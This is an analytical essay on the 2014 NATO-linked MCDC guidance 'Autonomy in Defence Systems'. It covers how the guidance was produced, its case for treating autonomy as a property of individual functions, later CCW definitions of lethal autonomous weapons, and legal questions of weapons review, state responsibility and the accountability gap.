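# The 2014 policy guidance "Autonomy in Defence Systems" of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign

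## How the guidance came about and what kind of document it is

*Autonomy in Defence Systems*, by Kuptel and Williams (2014), is a policy guide of about thirty pages on military machines that carry out tasks without human intervention. A group of states working with NATO's Allied Command Transformation published it on 29 October 2014. The group mainly advises defence policymakers to ask which of a machine's functions run without a person and how much control people keep over each, instead of asking whether the whole machine is autonomous. The group also concluded that existing international law covers such machines and does not forbid them if they can comply with it. Most of the rest is practical advice on developing, buying and operating them.

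### The campaign behind it

The guidance came out of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme in which the United States and its partners work on shared military problems. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2023 Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the programme's aim as "non-materiel solutions to capability gaps". In practice that means concepts, handbooks and planning guides, rather than equipment, for countries that have to operate together.

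The US Joint Staff set up MCDC in 2013 through J7, its directorate for force development. According to *Born Multinational* (Robinson 2018), the earlier American-led Multinational Experiments had concentrated on trying out concepts, but the Joint Staff wanted MCDC to deliver things that forces could use. Each cycle lasts 24 months: six for analysis and planning, sixteen for the work and two for approval. Members propose problems, and whoever proposes one must recruit other members to work on it. Projects that attract enough interest and resources go ahead.

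MCDC's *Closing the Gaps in Multinational Operation*, an overview from the 2017–18 cycle, describes how the programme runs. A steering group of senior officers and officials sets the direction, and J7 designates its chair. Below the steering group, each member country or organisation has a national director who manages its share of the work, and a secretariat of J7 staff handles daily business. Members take part as contributors, who supply experts, facilities and money, or as observers, who are not required to supply these.

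In 2013–14 the programme brought together 19 nations, NATO and the European Union, but only a minority of them worked on autonomy. Because of how MCDC picks its projects, the list of contributors mostly shows who was interested enough to pay for the work. It would be a mistake to read the guidance as the agreed view of all 19 nations.

The theme of that first cycle was "Combined Operational Access", and the autonomy project's full name was "Role of Autonomous Systems in Gaining Operational Access". Operational access means getting a force into the area where it has to act and keeping enough freedom of action there to do the job. The European Defence Agency's *MCDC Campaign 2013-2014* (2013) presents the theme as the next step after the last of the Multinational Experiments, which dealt with access to the "global commons", the areas that no state owns. The cycle's seven projects also covered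 subjects such as cyber operations, strategic communication and operations near coasts.

Unmanned vehicles can help a force gain access because a commander can send them where the danger to a crew would be too great, and those that can navigate by themselves can carry on after an enemy has cut the radio link. Even so, the finished guidance covers access only briefly. Kuptel and Williams list better access among the benefits of unmanned platforms and return to "denied areas" in a passage on rescue and medical machines. Otherwise they write about autonomy in general and give little advice on how to break into a defended area.

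### Who wrote it, and with what authority

Allied Command Transformation led the project. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States contributed. Germany, the European Union, the Netherlands and Sweden were observers, though the Dutch did a substantial amount of work. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were not NATO members at the time.

The team started from the problem that coalitions understood autonomous systems poorly and needed guidance on developing them, using them and defending against them. It ran five studies:

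- Allied Command Transformation led the study of definitions, on what "autonomy" means.
- Switzerland led the legal study, which dealt mainly with weapons.
- The United States and Allied Command Transformation jointly led a study of human factors and ethics. "Human factors" here covers how people work with machines, and what that does to organisations and training.
- Allied Command Transformation led the study of military operations, on benefits and difficulties in use.
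- The Czech Republic led the technology study.

Allied Command Transformation therefore led or co-led three of the five. The document lists two people as representing its authors, and no other drafters. Both worked on the project for that command, Lieutenant Colonel Artur Kuptel as the command's national director in MCDC and Andrew Williams as its lead analyst. The legal part is based on the work of what Kuptel and Williams call an internationally recognised panel of experts, whose members they do not name.

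The guidance is not binding. Its preface presents it as a recommendation for nations and international organisations to consider, and states that it does not necessarily reflect the official views of any of them, including NATO. It is intended for senior people in defence ministries, industry and universities.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" is also unusual for an MCDC product. The same cycle's project on combined fires produced a guidebook of repeatable procedures that nations could use to assess their own forces and pool the results. One of the maritime projects produced a guide built around eight practices for commanders. The autonomy guidance offers policymakers positions to take and questions to ask, but no procedure that a staff officer could follow.

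A more serious limitation is that the guidance has no references. Kuptel and Williams left them out for clarity and sent readers to a separate proceedings report, available from the MCDC secretariat, which held the findings of the five studies, the workshop records and a full reference list. A web search found no public copy of that report. Readers can judge advice to use a word carefully from the reasoning given, but the legal conclusions are harder to accept without sources because the guidance only outlines them and leaves the full analysis to the proceedings.

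### Scope and layout

The guidance covers air, land and sea, and gives the same advice for all three, with no separate chapter on aircraft or ships. It acknowledges that space and cyber operations are important but does not cover them, although the project's experts thought cyber attack and defence raised distinct issues that needed more research.

The guidance's time frame is about five years, roughly to the end of 2019. Kuptel and Williams meant this as the period in which policymakers should deal with the issues, and they expected many of the underlying developments to take decades. This is a sensible way to plan, but it makes the guidance hard to assess, because a warning that had not come true by 2019 may have been early.

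The guidance has an introduction followed by six subject areas, each ending in a box of recommendations. There are 19 recommendations: five on human factors, four on law, three each on definitions and military operations, and two each on ethics and public awareness. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of a subject's weight, since ethics has only two but one of the longest discussions in the document. Public awareness had no study of its own, while the Czech technology study got no subject area and seems to appear mainly in the closing chapter. That chapter lists five research priorities, including how to counter an enemy's autonomous systems, and ends with four principles for policymakers, which concern the responsibility of commanders, compliance and risk, research across disciplines, and international cooperation.

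### The policy scene in 2014

Few governments had a public position on military autonomy when the team was writing. Most handled the subject, if at all, through ordinary legal review and procurement. The main exception was the United States, whose Department of Defense had issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012.

International discussion, however, had picked up quickly. Chatham House, a London think tank, convened experts in February 2014, and the International Committee of the Red Cross did the same in Geneva in March. In May the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), 117 states at the time, held their first meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons". The CCW already banned or restricted other weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can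 select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Some such weapons already existed. Paul Scharre describes a few in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, the 2015 NATO volume that grew out of the project. One is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and flies into one that fits its target description. But these weapons were rare, and in general people still chose the specific targets.

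Kuptel and Williams credit advocacy groups, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, with part of the momentum at the UN. By the time of the NATO volume, more than 50 non-governmental organisations had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners wanted a treaty banning these weapons. It is strange that the guidance's sketch of the policy scene omits this demand, since its readers would have to respond to it. The sketch mentions the campaign mainly as a stimulus to debate and cites the phrase "killer robots" as an example of ambiguous terminology.

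The team's subject was broader than weapons. Kuptel and Williams also point to civilian rule-making, such as laws on self-driving cars in several American states and the European Union's work on airspace for unmanned aircraft. They worried that the argument over weapons would crowd out discussion of other uses, such as navigation or sorting information for an overloaded operator.

### Unmanned, autonomous, and the "loop"

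Some of the confusion the team complained about comes from treating "unmanned" and "autonomous" as the same thing. A vehicle is unmanned if nobody is on board, whether a person or software is steering it. The American MQ-9 Reaper is unmanned, but people on the ground fly it remotely. According to Scharre, hobby drones on sale for under $1,000 had more autonomy than the Reaper. Conversely, some military aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit have autonomous software that takes over the controls if the pilot is disoriented and about to fly into the ground.

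The guidance also distinguishes the platform from the system. The platform is the part that carries out the task, such as the aircraft. The system includes the platform along with its crew, control station and communication links. "Unmanned" therefore describes only the platform, and an unmanned aircraft can belong to a system that involves many people. Some tasks take place entirely on the platform, while others are spread across the system, with software in the aircraft doing one part and a computer or a person at the control station doing another. Readers therefore cannot tell how much control people have by looking at the aircraft alone.

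The most common shorthand for human control is the "loop", meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre sets out the usual three positions:

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person before it continues.
- With a human *on* the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can step in if something goes wrong. Many defences against incoming rockets and missiles work like this, because an attack can arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. Scharre counts at least 30 nations that had such defences or were developing them.
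- With a human *out of* the loop, the machine performs the function and nobody is able to intervene.

These labels don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A land mine may contain only a mechanical switch, yet the human is out of the loop from the moment someone arms it. The labels also don't fit a whole vehicle very well, since a drone might land itself with a person on the loop but wait for a person's approval before it fires. Kuptel and Williams prefer to speak of the "level of human control" over a given function, which allows for more than three settings.

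### What came directly out of the project

In 2015, the year after the guidance, Allied Command Transformation published a book of thirteen chapters edited by Williams and Scharre. In the foreword, General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the French officer who headed the command, writes that the book originated in the MCDC project and elaborates on the contributions of the project's experts. Williams wrote on definitions. Roberta Arnold, a Swiss military magistrate, covered the law, and Chris Mayer, who taught philosophy at West Point, covered ethics. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the American directive.

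Because the proceedings report is inaccessible, the book is probably the best available substitute for the guidance's missing references. It is an imperfect one because several authors were new, everyone wrote in a personal capacity, and the chapters came out after the recommendations they might seem to support. The book's title also uses the term "autonomous system", although the guidance had urged "extreme caution" with it. Kuptel and Williams thought it would be ideal to drop the term, but conceded that too many people already used it.

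They had also asked for follow-up studies in the next MCDC cycle, and they got one. The 2015–16 programme included a project called Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems, again under Allied Command Transformation, this time with fourteen nations contributing. It took up the part of the original problem that the guidance had mostly left for later research, namely defence against an opponent's machines. CJOS COE's *Cutting the Bow Wave* (2016), the yearly magazine of a NATO-accredited centre for naval operations in Norfolk, lists four planned products:

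- a study of how the technology would develop and what it would mean for operations
- a concept for countering such systems
- a review of how nations assess and regulate new technology
- a policy review for senior officials

The project's first objective, "Objective 0", was to formalise definitions of unmanned autonomous systems. The guidance had advised against trying to define "autonomous systems" at all, so apparently even the next project under the same command did not take up the guidance's main point.

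It is hard to judge how much the second project achieved. Robinson counts it among the campaign's useful results, but his description repeats the stated aims almost word for word and reports no findings. None of the nine projects he lists for 2017–18 has autonomy as its declared subject. The closest is a German and Dutch project on command and control, which MCDC describes as partly a study of how emerging technologies affect the way commanders work. The campaign itself continued, and the British government's collection of its publications, *Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC)* (2017), gained a title on command and control across several domains as late as December 2024.

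## Autonomy as a property of functions, not of whole machines

Kuptel and Williams wanted officials to talk about functions because they thought the usual vocabulary led people to argue about the label and neglect the question of how much control humans keep.

### The case against "autonomous system"

Kuptel and Williams start from the literal meaning of autonomy, self-government, which they treat as a property of "sentient and intelligent creatures". In their view, a machine can at most have functions that look autonomous, and how autonomous they look depends on the level of human control and the complexity of the surroundings. They think many people in defence do not realise this and either misuse the word or become more cautious than they need to be.

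Kuptel and Williams add that a military system may have millions of functions, and usually only some of them run without a person. Calling the whole system autonomous does not specify which ones, and navigation, fuel management and the release of a weapon raise very different policy questions. The label therefore distracts from what they consider the real issue, "the level of human control necessary and possible over a machine".

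The guidance also compares autonomy with radio. Calling a vehicle a "radio-enabled" platform may have made sense when radios were new, but the phrase no longer distinguishes anything now that practically every military platform has a radio. Williams, in his chapter on definitions in the 2015 NATO volume, expects "autonomy-enabled" to become equally pointless.

The point about functions is much stronger than the point about sentience. Technical terms often depart from their literal meaning, as "memory" does in computing. The literal meaning of autonomy also probably does not require sentience, since the dictionary entry that Williams reproduces begins with self-governing communities and countries. Scharre, in the same volume, thinks that reserving the word for beings with intelligence and free will adds little clarity, because people still debate whether humans have free will. But the argument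 about functions does not depend on the claim about sentience. Even if a machine were autonomous in the fullest sense, officials would need to know what it does alone and who can stop it.

### The proposed definition

Williams compared definitions from standards bodies, defence ministries and the engineering literature, and drew up seven features of an autonomous "agent". Such an agent has goals, senses itself and its surroundings, interprets what it senses, weighs this against its goals, makes decisions, evaluates the consequences and adapts. Experts discussed the list at a project workshop but could not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system. The features fitted insects as well as robots, so computer scientists at the workshops suggested that the definition should mention programming.

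The team ended up defining "autonomous functioning" instead. Williams explains the wording piece by piece:

- "The ability of a system, platform, or software" keeps the platform separate from the wider system. It also covers functions that exist only in a computer program.
- "To complete a task without human intervention" is the main criterion. It applies to one task at a time, so people may still control everything else.
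- The behaviour must result from "the interaction of computer programming with the external environment". This excludes animals.
- The platform may perform the task alone or share it with other parts of the system, such as a computer on the ground.
- The behaviours "may include" reasoning and problem solving, adaptation to unexpected situations, self-direction, and learning. Earlier definitions had required a full set of features, but workshop participants preferred a looser test, under which one of these is enough. Williams warns that what looks like learning in a machine may differ from learning in animals.
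- Several things settle which functions are autonomous and how far operators can "direct, control or cancel" them: design trade-offs, the complexity of the mission, the surroundings, and legal or policy limits. The same function may therefore be under tighter control in one operation than in another.
- Automated functions also need no human intervention, but they run on fixed inputs, rules and outputs, which makes them "deterministic and largely predictable". Williams treats this contrast as an optional addition.

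Williams also objected to the milder phrase "system with autonomous capabilities", because it still implies that autonomy is a quality of the machine. He preferred "autonomous functioning in a system", or "system with autonomous functions" when a writer has to refer to a particular machine. The guidance uses "system with autonomous capabilities" throughout.

### Why not a scale of levels?

Engineers had already tried to measure autonomy in levels, partly so that defence leaders could track whether a programme's machines were becoming more autonomous. The best-known scale, by Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

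Williams grants that policymakers can grasp such a scale easily. But the numbers only rank the levels, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. The scale also doesn't refer to particular functions, so a machine whose functions are under different degrees of control has no obvious place on it.

Proud and colleagues, working for NASA's Johnson Space Center, partly fixed this. They set out eight levels for each of four kinds of function: observing, orienting (making sense of what has been observed), deciding and acting. A machine can then score, for example, 7 for observing and 2 for acting. Williams objects that nobody knows how to combine such scores, and there are 4,096 possible sets of scores. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the functions.

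Under the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analysts break a mission into subtasks and score each one for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the human's part in it. They then combine the subtask scores into a weighted average that describes the whole. Averaging seems a poor way to inform policymakers, because many harmless subtasks could hide a dangerous one that nobody supervises.

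In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many of these studies and recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. It found that the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together, and that a system can be at several levels at once. The task force proposed that designers state which mental tasks fall to people and which to computers, show how this division changes between mission phases and levels of command, and make the resulting trade-offs visible.

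According to Scharre, the trouble arises because people use "autonomy" for three different things: the relationship of command between human and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, and the type of decision it makes. These vary independently. A mine and a toaster are equally simple and equally unsupervised, but the mine's task is far more dangerous. A very sophisticated machine may still need a person's approval at every step. A single scale can't capture this, because a machine can be more sophisticated without being under less human control.

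### One aircraft, function by function

Williams briefly mentions a reconnaissance aircraft that flies, selects targets and processes data by itself. The table adds details for a hypothetical version with no one on board and a crew on the ground.

| Function | Who decides | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the search area | The commander | The commander |
| Flying the route | Software, within the chosen area | The operator, while the radio link works |
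| Avoiding a collision | Software | Nobody, in the time available |
| Picking objects to photograph | Software, from categories that staff chose | The operator, while the radio link works |
| Sorting the images | Software on the ground | An analyst, who can return to the originals |
| Reporting a find to other units | An analyst | The analyst's superior |
| Responding to a lost link | Software, on instructions set before take-off | Nobody, until the link returns |

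Whether this is "an autonomous aircraft" is not a useful question, because the level of human control differs between functions. It also depends on the situation. If an enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer cancel the route or the photography, even though the software has not changed.

If the air force now adds a missile, it might require an analyst to approve each shot, or it might let the software fire at anything in an approved category. A single new row in the table would show this major difference, while the label "autonomous aircraft" would fit both armed versions and the unarmed one.

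### What officials should say

Kuptel and Williams urge caution with the word "autonomous" and advise officials to state the level of human control, who is accountable and what type of decision the machine makes. They advise those who do use "autonomous system" to add parts of the definition to their documents, presentations and speeches as a caveat. The full definition is about 150 words long, so few speakers are likely to follow this advice.

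"Autonomy in Defence Systems" doesn't follow its own advice very well on treating autonomy as a property of functions rather than whole machines. The introduction describes autonomy as the extent to which "a system, platform, or specific functions" can operate under varying oversight, which allows whole systems to have it. The legal and ethical chapters refer to "autonomous systems" almost throughout. One recommendation is that states have a legal review process for "any autonomous systems" they develop or acquire, and the loose wording leaves it unclear whether this includes an unarmed lorry that steers itself.

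"Autonomy in Defence Systems" recommends that national and international standards bodies issue guidance on terms, and that nations agree on a standard for expressing the level of human control. Such a standard is needed because countries have different rules about what machines may do on their territory, and because members of a coalition need to know which functions of a partner's machine are autonomous, which decisions it may make and how it will interact with their own people and machines.

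This is probably the guidance's most useful proposal on terminology, but it fits poorly with the criticism of levels. A standard for expressing human control would presumably need some graded categories, such as "acts only after approval" and "acts unless vetoed". Sheridan had already written such categories, as had Proud's team, which applied them to separate functions, consistent with the guidance. Adding the grades up into one score for the whole machine would be a mistake.

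The advice on public debate follows from the same argument. Kuptel and Williams complain that the media confuse how a system is used with the autonomous functions it may have. An objection to drone strikes, for example, may apply equally to an aircraft that a pilot flies remotely. They want officials to start open discussion early instead of reacting to headlines, to explain uses of autonomy other than weapons, and to run campaigns that "correctly inform the public".

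The complaint is fair, but better terminology won't satisfy people who object to a machine choosing whom to kill, because they already object to one specific function. Kuptel and Williams seem to partly accept this, since they want the closest scrutiny for weapons and acknowledge that the public may reject something legal if it seems illegitimate or unethical.

### Where automated ends and autonomous begins

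The guidance's line between automated and autonomous functions is hard to apply. Williams believes that most defence systems now called autonomous are really automatic. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who wrote a later chapter of the NATO volume, adopts the project's definition but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She classifies the radar-hunting Harpy and sea mines that release a torpedo when a ship passes as autonomous, and a tripwire landmine as merely automated.

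It is not obvious why the sea mine and the landmine should fall on different sides of the line between automated and autonomous weapons. The Harpy is also hard to classify. It reacts to an environment its makers could not foresee in detail, but it does so by comparing radar signals with stored parameters, which sounds like a fixed rule. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) lists it among automated weapons.

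Modern image recognition makes the problem worse. Once engineers have trained a neural network and fixed its settings, the same image will normally produce the same answer, so the network is deterministic, as an automated function should be. But nobody can reliably predict what it will do with an image unlike those in its training. The definition is based on the assumption that a deterministic function is also largely predictable, which doesn't hold for such a network.

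Williams mentions the objection that an autonomous process might just be a very complicated automatic one, and replies that true self-government requires software that learns and adapts. He also thinks the distinction between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to how much control people should have. This is mostly right, because an unsupervised mine is dangerous however simple its mechanism. Predictability does matter, since a commander has more reason to keep the power to cancel a function if its behaviour might be surprising. But officials can ask about predictability directly, without first deciding whether to call the function autonomous.

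Crootof's chapter defines an autonomous weapon system as one that employs autonomous functioning, without specifying which function. The Guardium, an Israeli border vehicle, can drive itself and can also carry weapons. Her wording would seem to include it because it drives itself, even if a person controlled every shot. The guidance was trying to remove this ambiguity, which returns as soon as someone uses the definition to classify whole weapons.

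### How others define autonomous weapons

Most other definitions avoid this by naming the functions that make a weapon autonomous. The American directive of 2012 already used the now common test of whether a weapon, once activated, can choose and attack its targets by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and Sari quotes a 2026 ICRC definition that is also based on whether the weapon selects and engages targets without a human. Under these definitions, a missile carrier that only drives itself is not an autonomous weapon. The definitions keep the term that the guidance tried to avoid, but give it a fairly clear meaning.

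The states in the CCW have moved in the same direction. Their July 2024 draft, which the British advocacy group Article 36 (2024) reproduced with comments, described a weapon system that can "select and engage a target" after activation. The December 2025 version, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses "identify, select, and engage". Some delegations worried that a weapon would now have to do three things alone instead of two to qualify. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the Chair added a subparagraph to address the concern.

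The expert group adopted its latest wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that states later postponed treaty negotiations and will keep talking until 2028. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the wording as covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must result in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the version in the draft report, which it considered "workable and principled".

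According to a United Nations transcript made by automatic speech recognition, the Chair explained shortly before adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its design purpose or primary function. The Chair added that a weapon may fall outside the description if personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, but falls inside it if they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in that category to attack.

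On this reading the Harpy seems to qualify, because its users specify a type of radar, the weapon finds one, and the attack could kill the radar's crew. Nobody has to decide whether its software is automated or autonomous. The CCW wording thus supports Williams's view that the distinction can usually be set aside.

But the CCW description is based on what a system can do, whereas in the guidance Kuptel and Williams also cared about how much control people have in a particular use. A weapon with an autonomous mode would fit the CCW description even if its crew always switched that mode off. States also disagree about what human control requires. In the same transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control.

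Sari takes the functional view further than the guidance did, arguing that even "selecting a target" involves more than one function. In NATO practice, staff narrow a pool of possible targets in stages, and an autonomous weapon would normally perform only the last stage. An operator might tell it to look for enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon would then find a particular vehicle. Anyone who says that the machine selected the target leaves out the operator's part. Sari therefore wants definitions to focus on how the operator and system divide the work, which is close to what the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012.

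He also sees a problem with drawing any boundary around the system. Earlier CCW drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which he reads as components the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that components operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so EJIL: Talk! warns that it may be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the autonomous weapon. The guidance allowed for functions spread across a system, but it did not consider a system whose components keep changing.

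None of this shows that the CCW states or the ICRC took the functional view from the guidance. The American directive, which defines autonomous weapons by what they do to targets, predates the guidance by two years. The clearest evidence of influence comes from people close to the project. In the NATO volume, Mayer and Crootof adopt the guidance's definition, and Scharre cites the guidance when he recommends speaking of "autonomous functions".

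## Weapons review, responsibility and the decision to kill

The functions that worry people most are those that can kill, and officials first need to know whether the law allows a machine to perform them. Kuptel and Williams give three legal conclusions:

- International law does not forbid states to delegate military functions to machines, provided that people can use the machines in full compliance with it.
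- States must review new weapons and make sure that any autonomous ones can comply with the law in practice.
- The existing rules on the responsibility of states and individuals "appear to adequately regulate" the harm that such machines may cause.

No treaty specifically bans autonomous functioning in weapons, but the rest of the conclusion on delegation is close to a truism, since the law doesn't forbid other weapons that people can use lawfully either. The conclusion therefore depends on its proviso, which Kuptel and Williams word in two ways. Their list of conclusions requires that people be able to *use* the system lawfully, while the summary at the end of the chapter requires that the system be able to *perform its tasks* lawfully. A sea mine that can't tell a warship from a ferry might meet the first condition if a navy lays it where no ferries sail, but it would fail the second, which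 is stricter.

Crootof takes the more permissive view in the 2015 NATO volume. She accepts that autonomous weapons generally can't distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, but considers them lawful where civilians are at little risk, as in Korea's demilitarised zone.

### Reviewing a weapon before adopting it

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Arnold cites the article in her chapter of the NATO volume, though Kuptel and Williams don't name the source of the duty.

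The Protocol had 173 parties when Crootof wrote. The United States is not one of them but reviews its weapons anyway. According to Crootof, many other weapon-producing states outside the treaty also accept the duty to review weapons, and many lawyers think it binds every state as customary law, because a state that may not use certain weapons has to check that it isn't fielding one. But surveys by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have found only a limited number of states with a known review procedure, and those states rarely publish the results.

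A reviewer mainly asks whether users can aim the weapon at a lawful target and limit its effects, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Biological weapons fail because users can't aim them or limit their effects, and poisoned bullets fail because they cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer also looks for other rules that apply, including some from outside the law of armed conflict. Crootof gives the law of the sea as an example for weapons on ships. A reviewer could approve a weapon only in some settings, such as on the open sea but not near a port.

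Autonomy makes it much harder to assess how well a weapon can be aimed. A reviewer can fire a hundred shells on a range and learn roughly how the next thousand will behave. But an autonomous weapon responds to what its sensors encounter, and no range can reproduce every combination of weather, decoys and civilian traffic. If the software keeps learning after the review, the weapon is no longer the one the lawyers approved, and an ordinary software update can raise the same problem.

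Arnold concedes that users may find increasingly complex systems harder to predict, and wants states to account for this when they test them under Article 36, but she doesn't explain how. The obvious options are to freeze the system's learning before the review or to repeat the review after each significant change. Either would slow improvements that an army may want quickly.

### Whether the commander was reasonably justified

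A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
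- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to avoid mistakes and limit civilian harm.

Kuptel and Williams ask whether commanders and operators were "reasonably justified" in using an autonomous system in a particular environment. They don't demand perfection, but they put a heavy burden on states to ensure that feasible precautions could not have prevented a mistake. Their test resembles the usual standard for proportionality. Crootof cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected from the information available.

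The test is sensible, but with an autonomous weapon people make the judgment when they release it, which may be long before it strikes. Suppose a commander sends a weapon at nine to search for armoured vehicles along an empty road, and by eleven refugees are using it. The release was reasonable given what the commander knew, but a soldier watching the road at eleven would hold fire. The commander's judgment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches and the larger the area, so limits on time and area are probably the most practical way to meet the test.

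Kuptel and Williams also want commanders to "fully understand" how a system will respond to battlefield situations. Taken literally, this would exclude almost any system that adapts to the unexpected, the kind the guidance covers. Crootof asks for an "adequate understanding" of the surroundings and of the weapon's abilities and limits, which seems more realistic.

### Why policing is different

Armed forces also guard buildings, control crowds and support the police. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs these tasks. Soldiers in war may attack enemy combatants because of their status, but officers enforcing the law may use deadly force only because of what a person is doing. A machine used for law enforcement would therefore have to recognise an immediate danger to life, estimate the harm its own force would do and determine whether any milder means remained. Kuptel and Williams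 expect machines without these abilities to violate human rights, and so require human operators to be appropriately involved.

Arnold distinguishes this from a problem unrelated to autonomy. A government that draws up a list of people to kill in a police operation may be ordering extrajudicial killings, whether a machine or an officer carries them out.

The contrast between status and behaviour is useful but slightly oversimplified. Even in war, soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and they recognise such people mostly by their behaviour. A weapon that could identify uniforms perfectly could therefore still attack people who are protected.

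### When a malfunction kills civilians

Suppose the army of State A releases a weapon to find and destroy tank transporters in State B. The software mistakes a line of grain lorries for transporters, and the weapon kills twelve drivers. The weapon had made the same mistake in a trial, and the army's testers had recorded it, but nobody followed it up.

A state that breaches international law must stop the breach and repair the harm, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Arnold applies the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. A state that alleges a breach must show that the conduct is attributable to the other state and that it broke one of that state's obligations.

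The weapon's actions are easy to attribute to State A, because its soldiers released the weapon and a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I. Arnold adds that a state remains liable if a machine exceeds its instructions, just as it does when an official exceeds his authority. Crootof speculates that very autonomous machines might one day resemble private actors, whose conduct is not automatically attributed to the state. There seems little reason for a court to accept this about a weapon that an army bought and launched.

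State A might plead force majeure, which excuses a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails here because a state can't rely on force majeure if its own negligence or recklessness led to the harm, and State A had a warning from the trial. Arnold notes that even a successful defence would leave the question of compensation open.

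The harder issue is whether State A broke the law. The law of armed conflict doesn't forbid every killing of civilians, and an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake after taking feasible precautions has usually not violated it. Because State A neglected the trial, State B has a good case that the precautions fell short. Had State A not neglected it, State A could accept that the strike was its own act and still deny owing anything. Kuptel and Williams are right that autonomy doesn't limit a state's responsibility, but this only settles whether the strike is attributable to State A, not whether it was a breach.

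They expect the main practical problem to be the lack of effective remedies. Only another state can bring a claim under the law of state responsibility, so the drivers' families would depend on State B to bring one or have to seek a remedy elsewhere. If they sued in State B's courts, State A could usually claim immunity. In a civil war, the victims may be citizens of the state that killed them, so the main recourse is human rights law. Arnold suggests that governments could agree on compensation when nobody can identify the exact fault.

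Kuptel and Williams reply that victims of ordinary weapons face the same obstacles. This is true, but it doesn't make the remedies adequate.

### Criminal responsibility and the "accountability gap"

War crimes prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind. Kuptel and Williams think existing criminal law is "likely sufficient" because people will program, deploy and approve these machines much as they do other weapons. They think commanders and operators remain liable for crimes they commit or order through a machine, and for those they fail to prevent, report or prosecute.

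However, the guidance makes this "subject to the requirements of subjective criminal intent", which probably decides the case of the lorries. The operator meant to destroy tank transporters, the commander expected the weapon to work, and the machine can't intend anything. Probably nobody committed a war crime, although domestic law might allow a charge of negligence against whoever neglected the trial. A commander who had read the trial report and sent the weapon over a busy road anyway would be much more likely to be convicted. One who deliberately used it to kill civilians would be as guilty as if he had used a rifle.

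Human Rights Watch calls the lack of a culpable person an "accountability gap". In its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, it argued that command responsibility doesn't close the gap, because it makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes and a machine can't commit a crime. Superiors might also lack the knowledge to foresee a failure or the time to stop it. Civil claims would rarely help, since American law, for example, largely shields the military and its contractors. Human Rights Watch repeated the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which also covers policing and treats the gap as a threat to victims' right to a remedy.

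Crootof, too, thinks international law hasn't settled who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes. She expects it to be sometimes the operator, sometimes the programmer and sometimes the manufacturer, and would let national legal systems try different approaches first.

One reply is that accidents with ordinary weapons leave the same gap in responsibility. If a bomb's fin jams and the bomb hits a school, nobody goes to prison unless someone was at fault. But if armies let software choose more of their targets, such cases could become more common and harder to trace.

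Another reply is that criminal law is the wrong remedy. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations involving their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted wilfully. This seems a better answer to the case of the lorries than a prosecution, because the families might be compensated even though no one committed a crime. But it would require new law, so anyone who gives this reply concedes that the present rules are inadequate.

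The accountability gap Human Rights Watch describes is therefore real, but it is narrower than the term suggests and mainly concerns harm that nobody intended or knowingly risked. The guidance seems right that people can be held responsible for deliberate crimes.

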